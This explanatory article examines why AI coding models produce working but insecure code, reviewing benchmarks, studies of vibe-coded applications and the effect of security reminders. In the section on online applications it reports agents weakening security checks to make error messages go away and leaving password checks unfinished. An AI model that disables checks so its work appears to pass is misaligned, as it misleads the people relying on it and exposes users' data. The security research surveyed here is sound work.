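# Why AI models write code that works but leaves out security checks

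## What is the happy-path problem in AI-written code?

A program's happy path is what it does when every input is well formed and every user is honest. For example, a customer enters a real card number, the shop accepts it and the order goes through. AI models usually write code that handles this path correctly. The happy-path problem is that the same code often lacks the checks that would stop an attacker, and people who use the program as intended can't tell that they are missing.

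People who ask for a program describe the happy path, which is what should happen with the inputs they have in mind. They seldom mention the far more numerous inputs they haven't thought of, such as a name that contains code, a file name that leads outside its folder, or an order for minus three books. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the program do something its owner would forbid, and attackers usually exploit it through one of these unmentioned inputs. Storing customers' passwords in readable form is an exception, because it makes a shop vulnerable even if nobody types anything strange.

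### A page that greets its visitor

Suppose someone asks a model for a web page that greets a user by name. With Flask, a popular Python toolkit for building websites, the obvious solution is four lines long:

```python
@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return f"<p>Hello, {name}!</p>"
```

The program takes the name from the web address and pastes it into the page, so a visit to `/hello?name=Ada` produces "Hello, Ada!". A functional test is a test that the program does what the request asked. Here it might look like this:

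```python
def test_greeting(client):
    page = client.get("/hello?name=Ada")
    assert "Hello, Ada!" in page.text
```

The program passes. But if the name in the address is `<script>alert("bad")</script>`, the program pastes that into the page too. Nothing in the page marks which part came from the site's owner and which from the address, so the visitor's browser runs the script.

This script only opens a box with the word "bad" in it, but an attacker could run a more harmful one in other people's browsers. *CWE-79*, a reference entry from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes such an attack on a nearly identical welcome page. The attacker hides the script in a link to the trusted site and sends it to them. When a victim clicks the link, the script runs as if the site had supplied it. It can read the cookie that keeps the victim logged in, or draw a fake login box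 that sends the victim's password to the attacker.

One function call repairs the page:

```python
    return f"<p>Hello, {escape(name)}!</p>"
```

Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. If a name contains `<script>`, escaping changes the tag to `&lt;script&gt;`, and the browser displays it as part of the name instead of running it as code.

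Both versions pass the functional test. They send the browser the same page for "Ada", so a test that uses only names made of plain letters can't tell them apart. A test that searches the page's source for "Hello, O'Brien!" would even pass the unsafe version and fail the escaped one, because `escape()` writes the apostrophe as `&#39;`. The visitor would see a normal apostrophe in both versions.

Pallets' *Quickstart*, the official introduction to Flask from the group that maintains it, documents the safe version. It shows the `escape()` call alongside this same attack, and says that most examples omit the call "for brevity". Flask's page templates also escape automatically, so a programmer or model that builds the page from a template is protected even without considering the attack.

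Models newer than those in the classic studies still make this mistake. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave the greeting task to QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). Its code worked but was open to the script attack. They then added a security reminder, a sentence in the request that asks for secure code. This time the model did reason about security, but it only stripped spaces from the ends of the name, which doesn't stop the attack. Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

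### Weaknesses, tests and static analysers

The "79" in the entry's title comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness that began in 2006. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 of them. Each CWE number identifies a type of mistake. The unescaped greeting page is a vulnerability in one program, and it belongs to the type CWE-79, or cross-site scripting. Cross-site scripting ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it did the year before. CWE-89, SQL injection, ranks second. It occurs when text from a user becomes part of a command to a database.

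A security test runs an attack on the program and passes if the attack fails. A test for the greeting page could send a request with a script as the name and check that no live `<script>` comes back. The plain version would fail this test and the escaped version would pass.

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a set of coding tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution that both work. One task asks for a function that forwards visitors to another address, but only within a given domain such as `example.com`. The insecure solution checks whether the host name ends in `example.com`. It correctly accepts `music.example.com` and passes the functional test, but it also accepts `attack-example.com`, which an attacker could register. The secure solution requires either an exact match or a dot before `example.com`, and that is almost the only difference between the two programs. The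 paired solutions show that code for these tasks can work and still be insecure, and that it can be made secure without losing functionality. Some of the security tests also measure running time or check for illegal memory access, since an attack can freeze or corrupt a program without changing its output.

Many studies have instead used a static analyser, a tool that looks for known insecure patterns in code without running it. This takes little effort and works on programs that are hard to set up and attack. But whether the tool finds a flaw depends on how the code is written. Peng and colleagues show a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, that catches an unsafe domain check when the domain appears directly in the comparison but misses it when the domain is first stored in a variable. Both versions of the check accept `a.example.com.attack.com`.

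Static analysers can also make the opposite error and flag safe code. Semgrep, the maker of another static analyser, warns against returning values straight from a Flask route, because that bypasses the template's escaping. The advice is sensible, but a rule that applied it literally would flag the repaired greeting page, which is safe. Running an attack avoids both kinds of error because the result depends only on whether the attack succeeds. But this method covers only the attacks somebody thought to write, so a program that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

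Researchers can measure the problem by running functional and security tests on the same tasks. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 80 pass the functional tests and 50 pass both the functional and the security tests. The joint pass rate is 50%. The functionality-security gap is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate, or 30 percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security tests, which is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. These measures don't always change together. If a better model passes the functional tests 95 times and both kinds of test 65 times, the gap is still 30 points, but the conditional vulnerability rate falls to about 32%.

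### How a code model is made

A code model is a large neural network that developers train in stages. Labs differ in the details and publish only some of them, but most follow the same outline.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes huge amounts of text, including public code, and predicts the next fragment at each point. Training adjusts its internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next a little more likely. The resulting model is very good at imitating its data, so if most greeting pages in the data lack an escape call, the greeting page it is most likely to write will lack one too.

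A model that only imitates text may well continue a request with more requests. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on pairs of requests and good answers until it reliably responds to a request by carrying it out.

Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers typically train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the original model so that its answers score well. A judge who tests the greeting page with their own name has no reason to prefer the escaped version unless they read the code and know what to look for.

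In reinforcement learning from tests, the model writes many programs for one task, a computer runs each program against functional tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. The greeting page earns the same reward with or without escaping. Whether this training only fails to teach the security check or can also teach a model to leave it out is a separate, harder question.

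### The 2021 Copilot study

Early code assistants relied mostly on pretraining. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Its model was descended from GPT-3 and trained further on code from GitHub. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) carried out the first systematic study of how secure Copilot's suggestions were. They wrote 89 unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

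The famous 40% figure covers only situations that Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose because a naive working answer could be insecure, so it is not the share of all Copilot code that is vulnerable. However, they checked each program only for the one weakness its scenario was about, using CodeQL where they could and judging the rest by hand, so they may have missed other weaknesses. They also did not test whether the programs worked. Some of the "safe" ones may therefore have been useless, and the study can't measure the gap between how often the code works and how often it is also secure.

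Copilot's results varied widely by scenario. In the scenario for a greeting page in Flask, only 2 of 21 completions were definitely vulnerable. Its top suggestion used a template, its third inserted the name without escaping it, and its fourth escaped it. Copilot did far worse in three scenarios in the language C where a program requests memory. On the happy path the request always succeeds, but it can fail, so a careful program checks the result before going on. Pearce and colleagues found that check missing in 58 of 66 completions.

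Another pair of scenarios suggests that much of Copilot's behavior was imitation. When Copilot had to write code that checks whether a user is a moderator, 11 of 22 completions had credentials, such as passwords or user names, written into the program itself. Pearce and colleagues then repeated the scenario with a few extra lines above it that loaded the database password from outside the program, as good practice recommends, and 1 of 22 completions had the flaw. They guessed that good practice in public code tends to appear near other good practice, so Copilot is more likely to follow good code with more good code.

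### Coding agents and pipelines

With Copilot in 2021, a person accepted or rejected every suggestion. A coding agent is a model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and repeats until it judges the task done. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The system gathers the request and the relevant files, the model plans and writes the code, and the surrounding software builds the program and runs its tests. Any error messages go back to the model, which revises the code and tries again. This works well for getting code to run, but a missing escape call produces no error message. If the tests cover only the happy path, the loop can end with the vulnerability still in the code.

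Jha and colleagues also sort these systems into six levels by what a human still has to approve. At level 0, a person approves each suggested line. At level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session. At level 4, the person sees only the finished result, which may be an app that is already running, and at level 5 the agent starts tasks on its own under a general policy. The same agent can operate at different levels depending on how people set it up. At higher levels, there are fewer occasions when a person might look at the code and wonder about the name field.

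Agents usually work inside a pipeline, the ordered stages code passes through before release, such as specification, writing, testing and review. A person, an agent or a simpler tool may handle each stage. A pipeline without a security review stage, whose only task is to look for vulnerabilities, can still produce software that works, at least for honest users.

### Three candidate causes

Imitation of public code explains why a model might first write the plain greeting page, but not why the flaw survives later training and testing. There are three main possible explanations for that.

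The simplest explanation is that users don't ask for security. Someone might ask for a page that greets the user, and get one, without ever mentioning security. Peng and colleagues kept hints about security out of their task descriptions to reproduce the common and risky case of a user who knows or cares little about it. If the request is the main cause, asking for secure code should fix much of the problem.

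Another explanation is that the problem starts earlier, with the training reward. If a model was trained on many tasks where only functional tests counted, adding security checks never increased the reward and could forfeit it by breaking a test. If this is right, a better-worded request would help only to a point, and the lasting fix would be to include security tests in the reward.

The third possible cause is the pipeline's budget. Looking for vulnerabilities takes time and computing, and customers often can't see the result, so it is an obvious thing to cut for a team that wants to save money. If this is the cause, the model's first draft matters less than whether anyone pays for a security review, and adding a review stage should make the code more secure. All three causes could affect the same greeting page, so measuring how much each contributes requires experiments that change one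 at a time.

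## How large is the gap between working code and secure code, and is it closing?

On a benchmark of short coding tasks, the best model in a 2026 study wrote code that worked but was insecure in 13% of its attempts. On a harder benchmark, made from real vulnerabilities, the same model did so in 64% of its attempts. The gap on the short tasks has narrowed since 2024, but the harder benchmark is too new to show a trend.

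### How researchers measure the gap

The functionality-security gap is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are vulnerable. It matters most to someone who ships whatever works, because it is their chance of shipping a vulnerable program.

Models give different answers to the same request, so researchers sample many programs per task and estimate how likely it is that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If b of the n programs for a task pass both kinds of test, the estimate is

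1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of k programs contains no program that passes both. The average over all tasks is called func-sec@k. The same formula with functional passes alone gives func@k, and the gap is func@k minus func-sec@k.

The score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. If only 2 of a model's 100 programs for a task both work and are secure, the model scores 0.02 on that task with one attempt and about 0.75 with fifty. A high score at fifty attempts shows that the model can write a secure version, but most users take the first program that works and couldn't pick the secure one out of fifty. The figures below are for one attempt unless otherwise noted.

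### Seven model families, three releases each

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) compares three successive releases from each of seven model families. The Google and OpenAI families are private. The other five come from Chinese companies and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model.

The tasks came from CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues that includes the `example.com` redirect. Each of its 119 tasks gives the model the first line of a function, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use, and the model writes the rest. The tasks cover 31 CWE types in five programming languages, and the prompts never mention security. Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 programs per task from each of 32 models, 380,800 in total, and ran the functional and security tests on all of them.

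In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first. The gap also narrowed by a statistically significant amount in every family, either at one attempt or at fifty, but did not close in any. Among the newest flagships, the gap at one attempt ranges from 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much each family's gap changed between its first and newest flagships.

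| Family | Period | Change at one attempt (points) | Change at fifty attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2024 to July 2026 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | Dec 2024 to Apr 2026 | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | Dec 2025 to June 2026 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Apr 2025 to Feb 2026 | −5.0 | not significant |
| Z.ai | July 2025 to June 2026 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Nov 2025 to June 2026 | −3.7 | not significant |
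| Google | Feb 2024 to Feb 2026 | not significant | −10.7 |

The periods are very different, so the table doesn't show which company is improving fastest. OpenAI improved by 17.5 points over 26 months, and MiniMax improved by 5.6 points in less than six months.

Google's working code is a good deal safer to ship than it was two years ago, although its row shows little change, partly because of how the gap is measured. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the functional tests in 69% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed them in 94%. The joint pass rate, which counts attempts that passed both the functional and security tests, rose by about as much, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. But the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working code that is vulnerable, fell from roughly 44% to 30%, as calculated from the published figures.

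OpenAI's improvement came almost entirely between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GPT-5's gap was about 10 points, slightly narrower than GPT-5.6 Sol's a year later. At fifty attempts, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened significantly at the middle release and then recovered. Developers who upgraded to that release got a model that was less likely to find a secure solution at all.

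Santos de Moura and colleagues also compared some companies' flagship models with their smaller, cheaper ones. Nine of the 22 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in eight of those the smaller model had the wider gap. The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at one attempt is narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

CWEval has been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen its tasks in training, and Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the improvement. Prior exposure can't explain why models failed to improve or got worse on some weaknesses.

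### Failures that stay, and failures that come back

Two types of weakness stayed near the maximum in almost every model. In log injection (CWE-117), a program writes text from a user into its log without removing line breaks. The models typically wrote something like this:

```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If the message contains a line break followed by a made-up timestamp and "Admin logged in", the log gains a second entry that looks genuine. An attacker can use this to hide a break-in or blame it on someone else.

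HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) results from the same mistake in a different place. Before a web page, the server sends a list of headers, one per line, which set things like cookies. If a user's text goes into a header with its line breaks intact, the user can add more headers or replace the page. The models' code checked that the header had the right data type but then inserted the text unchanged. GPT-5 was a partial exception, and more than half of its working programs were secure against this weakness. OpenAI's newest models lost some of that gain.

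Removing a line break takes one step, so these tasks aren't hard in the usual sense. Cross-site scripting, the flaw in the greeting page, is about as easy to fix, but results now differ between model families. OpenAI's newest flagship no longer made the mistake in any working program, while both of Qwen's newest models made it in all of theirs.

Some weaknesses got worse as models improved. In one group of tasks, the program has to search a text for something the caller supplies. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that did a plain text search. The newest ones write code that treats the input as a regular expression, a search pattern that can contain wildcards and repetitions. This is more flexible, but some patterns force the computer to try an enormous number of combinations, so an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can freeze the program.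 A test that searches for an ordinary word would not reveal this.

OpenAI's newest models also do worse than its first ones on out-of-bounds reads, where a program reads past the end of a piece of memory and may leak the data there. GPT-4o never made this mistake in its working programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. These results are less reliable than the overall gaps because several CWE types have only one or two tasks, so a model that writes one function differently can appear to have become worse at preventing a whole class of attack.

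### "Smarter, but not safer"

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues on the same benchmark, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, with ten programs per task, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. By that measure, the gap was 10 points for the newest GPT model, 17.7 for the newest Claude Sonnet and 25.2 for the newest Llama.

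Over four versions, the gap between working code and secure code narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude, according to Cannavale and colleagues' table. That is hard to call "marginal", as they do. Their figure of about 5 points is roughly what each family gained in its first upgrade. Only Llama fits the paper's title, because its gap didn't change significantly.

Cannavale and colleagues took the stagnation they saw in Llama as a sign of a difference between private and open-weight models. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at five open-weight families instead of one and found no such divide. DeepSeek improved about as consistently as OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has about as wide a gap as the newest Llama. The stagnation probably has more to do with Llama than with open models in general.

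Both studies found that models hardly improved at preventing log injection and response splitting, and that the newest private models were worse than older ones at preventing out-of-bounds reads. Cannavale and colleagues attribute the regression to newer models attempting low-level optimisations in C where older ones wrote conservative code. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off to keep it comparable with older versions, so it may do better in normal use.

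### A benchmark made from real vulnerabilities

CWEval's reference solutions average ten lines, but coding agents now write whole applications. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much larger tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Their benchmark, LSCBench, has 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities. The team comes from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. Alibaba supplied the computing, and its Qwen model is one of the six tested.

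Wu and colleagues based 115 of the vulnerabilities on entries in CVE, a public list of specific flaws in specific products. They ranked the candidates by the number of files and lines the official fix changed and the size of the project, then chose the hardest ones in each programming language. Five security experts created the other 35 from vulnerabilities in their own companies' Java code.

The team turned each vulnerability into three tasks. In the smallest, they removed the functions that had contained the flaw, and the agent had to rewrite them. In the next, the agent had to rewrite the affected files from scratch. In the largest, it had to rebuild a whole section of the project, up to about 8,000 lines. The agent received a description of what the missing code should do and could build and run the project. It had no internet access and couldn't see the tests.

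The descriptions had to be neutral, because a careless one might give away the fix or force the agent being tested to repeat the flaw. An AI agent that had not seen the fix wrote the drafts. Another agent, which had seen the fix, rewrote any clause that only the secure or only the vulnerable version could satisfy, and then the experts checked every clause. Qwen3.8-Max drafted and rewrote the descriptions and helped write the tests, which could have given it an advantage when it was tested itself. It came third of six, so any advantage was probably small.

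The team also checked the tests themselves. The original vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code had to pass both. They also pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which changes the program's text but not what it does. If this version passed the security tests, the tests were only matching words, so the team threw out the task.

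One task shows how small the difference between a secure program and an insecure one can be. The agent had to rebuild a service that attaches disks to a computer by running the system's `mount` command with options and paths from a database. All six models wrote programs that passed the functional tests. Four of the programs give the operating system the command and its arguments as a list. The other two, by Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, join them into one line of text and give it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If somebody stores a path that ends in a semicolon and another command, the shell runs that command too.

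The overall results from Wu and colleagues were as follows. The gap and the conditional vulnerability rate are worked out from their counts.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 66.0 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 67.3 | 75% |
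| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 65.8 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6 | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 74.9 | 82% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the narrowest gap in the table, but only because it wrote fewer working programs. Its working code was about as likely to be vulnerable as working code from Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 had the highest functional score and the worst security, so a buyer who looked only at functional benchmarks might have picked it first.

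Success on one version of a task didn't reliably carry over to the others. Claude Fable 5, again the best model, wrote secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models wrote a secure solution, but no single model did so for more than about 25%, so the models succeeded on partly different tasks. None of these requests mentioned security. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder, three of the four models they retested did much better.

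### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gap was 13 points on CWEval and 64 points on LSCBench, a far bigger difference than that between the gaps of any two models on LSCBench. On LSCBench, it ran as an agent at its highest reasoning effort and could build and test its code. That should have helped, so the way it ran doesn't explain the larger gap.

The length of the code doesn't explain much of the gap, since the shortest tasks in LSCBench were about as hard to secure as the longest. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate was 20.0% when it only had to fill in functions and 30.7% when it had to rebuild a section of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent rebuilding a section chooses its own checks, while one filling in functions tends to follow the structure of the old, vulnerable code. They write that the joint pass rate holds steady or rises with task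 size for every model, but their own table shows it falling for three of the six, most of all for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 22.7% to 16.0%.

The most likely explanation is therefore the choice of tasks. Peng and colleagues wrote small exercises around well-known mistakes that have standard fixes. Wu and colleagues took flaws that the developers of real projects had missed and kept the ones with the most complicated fixes. Many of these need more than a standard precaution, because the right behavior depends on a policy that the description doesn't state, such as which files a server may read. LSCBench's tests are also stricter, with a median of five security tests per vulnerability, and a program fails if any attack succeeds.

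These two figures, like the 40% from the 2021 Copilot study, come from tasks that all contain a security trap. A lot of ordinary code contains none, so the figures don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. If one function in fifty had a trap as hard as those in LSCBench, a gap of 64 points would mean that about 1.3% of all functions worked but were insecure.

Even a model that rarely makes security mistakes can produce mostly vulnerable applications, because each application gives it many chances to make one. Suppose an application involves 20 security decisions and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so about 64% of such applications would have at least one vulnerability.

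Results from other studies depend just as heavily on the task. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite one study that found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4, and another that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of C programs from nine models. In BaxBench (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models write the complete server side of an application, and attacks succeeded against around half of the applications that worked. SusVibes (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer in design to LSCBench, with 186 Python tasks for agents built from past security fixes.

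### The models of autumn 2026

The longitudinal studies and LSCBench do not cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for these models come from Veracode, a company that sells software for finding vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in the results. Its test has 80 short tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in the summer, gave an average security pass rate of 56%, up from 55% in the first edition a year earlier.

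In October the average rose to 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%. The announcement calls this a record, up from 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score rose by one percentage point in that time.

The rise in the average is also less impressive than it looks. The summer figure averages 11 models and the October one 18, so part of the change may come from which models Veracode included. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compared the two editions and found that nearly all the gain was in one kind of flaw. Scores for SQL injection and weak cryptography, already above 80%, barely changed. Cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, and the weakest models still passed only 44% to 50% of the tasks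 overall.

Veracode's figures can't be used to measure the gap between working and secure code, because the company doesn't test whether the code does what it should. It checks that the code compiles, then runs its own static analyser on it. Static analysers can also miss many weaknesses. In an older benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues describe, CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs, while people who read the code found it in 74%. This should be less of a problem for Veracode's figures, since the company says it chose four weaknesses that its analyser detects accurately.

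Veracode argues that models will keep failing at cross-site scripting and log injection because a model writing a single function has no information about where the function's inputs come from. That can't be the full explanation, because CWEval also consists of single functions, and OpenAI's newest flagship avoided cross-site scripting every time on that benchmark.

### Applications that people have put online

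Benchmarks show how models perform on tasks that researchers choose. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines applications that people have built for themselves. In vibe coding, a user describes an application in ordinary language and has an agent design and write it, often without reading the code.

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept a project only if AI had made the first contribution and at least 90% of both the later contributions and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. They then randomly sampled 200 of the 984 web applications that were online.

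Four combinations of AI agent and checklist then audited each application and produced 11,150 reports. The team merged duplicates and discarded reports that an AI checker couldn't confirm, which left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers examined each candidate separately and accepted it as a vulnerability only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it; 1,186 passed.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. The typical vulnerable application had six, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. The most common problem, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets users see or change things they have no right to.

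Some of these flaws are extreme cases of the happy-path problem. One application had a login page that looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking the password. A comment in the code said the password check would come later, but nobody had added it. A customer who typed the right password would have noticed nothing wrong. Deng and colleagues traced 50 vulnerabilities to unfinished work of this kind. Another 100 arose when an agent weakened a security check to get rid of an error message the check had caused.

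The audit seems to have been thorough. Two outside experts reviewed 20 projects without seeing the results and found nothing the audit had missed. But the sample consists of public projects by people who let AI do almost everything, and half the projects in the full collection received all their contributions within about eight days. A company that reviews its code before release may well do better.

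Real users' data has been at risk. CVE-2025-48757 records that sites built with Lovable had such weak database rules that anyone could read users' data without logging in. Deng and colleagues came across a healthcare platform that exposed a large amount of customer information. Neither account shows that a criminal took the data. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Archibald and Kaplan on the blog of the software company Databricks for cases in which attackers exploited agent-written code.

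### Would people have done better?

These results don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because neither the two CWEval studies nor Wu and colleagues tested human programmers on the same tasks. LSCBench would not allow a fair comparison with the original developers. Each of its tasks was included because a real project contained the vulnerability, so those developers would score close to zero.

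Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of hand-written applications, but they print their figures next to those from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues security risks on the web. For broken access control, OWASP's rate is 3.74% and theirs is 64%. They warn against a direct comparison because the two datasets differ in what they cover and how people searched for flaws, so the figures don't show that vibe coding makes the problem seventeen times as common. Their study used four AI auditors and two human reviewers per application, who will find flaws that a routine scan doesn't.

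Cannavale and colleagues cite two older studies of Copilot with mixed results. One found vulnerabilities in 30% of the Copilot-written snippets in public GitHub projects. The other had Copilot write code at points where a person had once introduced a vulnerability, and found that it didn't consistently repeat the mistake and sometimes wrote the fix.

An experiment by Perry and colleagues comes closer to answering the question because it compared people with and without an AI assistant. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, those who used the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. That confidence may do as much harm as the code, since people who believe their program is safe have little reason to check it. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite a review which found that novices in particular overestimate AI output and spend less time verifying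 it. But Perry and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022 with an assistant far weaker than today's models, and people still wrote much of the code themselves. The results therefore can't show how a 2026 agent that builds a whole application compares with a programmer who works alone.

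## Do models lack the knowledge, or do they fail to use it?

Models do both, but for well-known weaknesses the bigger problem is that they don't use what they know. Today's leading models can usually write a secure version of a short program, but they often don't unless the request points them towards it. On LSCBench, which is built from real vulnerabilities, adding a one-sentence security reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate from 25% to 46%. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the right behavior depended on a decision that nobody had told the model about.

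### What each explanation predicts

If a model has never learned that a name pasted into a web page can run as a script, reminding it about security shouldn't help much. It may add some checks, but probably the wrong ones, and it won't find the flaw if asked to review its own code.

If the model knows about script attacks but doesn't think of them while writing a greeting page, a reminder should help. Naming the weakness should help more, even without any advice. The model should also be able to spot the flaw afterwards.

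If a reminder containing no technical advice makes the code secure, the model must already have had the knowledge to secure it. A reminder that fails is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have it but not recognize that it applies. QwQ 32B, which responded to a reminder by stripping spaces from the visitor's name, could be an example of either.

Sometimes the model lacks information about the application rather than knowledge about security. For example, someone might ask for a page that lists a customer's orders without saying whether support staff may see it too. Only the shop's owner can answer that.

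### One added sentence

Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 LSCBench tasks, adding a sentence to each description to ask for code that meets the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Joint pass rate, no reminder | Joint pass rate, reminder | Change in functional pass rate (points) | Conditional vulnerability rate, reminder |
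|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 | 73% |

The first three models gained between 15 and 22 points, and their code worked about as often as before. The sentence doesn't explain how to prevent anything, so the models must already have known how. This makes it unlikely that insecure code comes only from ignorance.

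Most attempts still failed, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that models lack secure-coding knowledge even when reminded. They may be right, but this experiment doesn't show it, because the reminder doesn't specify which of the many possible vulnerabilities to guard against in a given task. A model could know the right defense and still implement the wrong one.

### Naming the weakness

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates spotting the risk from writing the code. One model reads the task and lists a few CWE types that could plausibly arise, without seeing any code or the benchmark's answer. A program checks the list against the CWE catalogue and adds the standard descriptions and advice to the request. A second model then writes the code.

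They tried this on six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with short tasks in C++, Java and Python. On average, 21.8% of the programs were rated safe with the plain request, 84.3% with a security reminder and 95.4% when the prompt named the task-specific risks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which hardly responded to the reminder on LSCBench, went from 17% to 71% with a reminder here. A reminder can evidently bring out some security knowledge in it, at least when the task is short.

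The 21.8% makes the models look worse than they are, because some of the tasks ask for unsafe code. One tells the model to use `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, to copy a long text into a space for ten characters. A model that follows the instruction is marked unsafe. The ratings also come from a small judge model, which agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 Python programs. It reads the code without running it and doesn't check whether the code does its job. In the `strcpy` example, the "safe" program shortened the text that the user wanted copied.

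Two control experiments by Xu and colleagues are more informative than the headline figures. Four smaller open-weight models averaged 33.9% when given a plain reminder and 91.2% when given the relevant risks.

- With randomly chosen CWE types in the same format, the average was 44.2%, so more text about security isn't enough. It has to be about the right weakness.
- With only the numbers and names of the relevant CWE types, and no descriptions or advice, the average was 88.0%.

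The name "SQL injection" doesn't explain how to prevent the attack. A model that starts writing safe code when the prompt includes that name must have already learned the defense but failed to connect it with the task.

However, the small models got that connection from a larger one, Gemma 4 31B. On the CWEval tasks, Gemma 4 31B included the exact weakness in its first three guesses 58% of the time, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the models it was helping, did so 9% of the time. So Gemma 3 4B seems to have learned many defenses without being able to identify when it needed them. This is less likely to be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could probably have written the list itself, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

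Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in what models write while reasoning. With a reminder, the share of QwQ 32B's reasoning texts on CWEval that contained any security-related word rose from 46% to 68%, but the share that mentioned the specific weakness the task was testing rose only from 15% to 22%. These are crude keyword counts, and even "validation" counts as a security word, but they are consistent with a reminder that prompts the model to consider security without telling it which weakness to look for.

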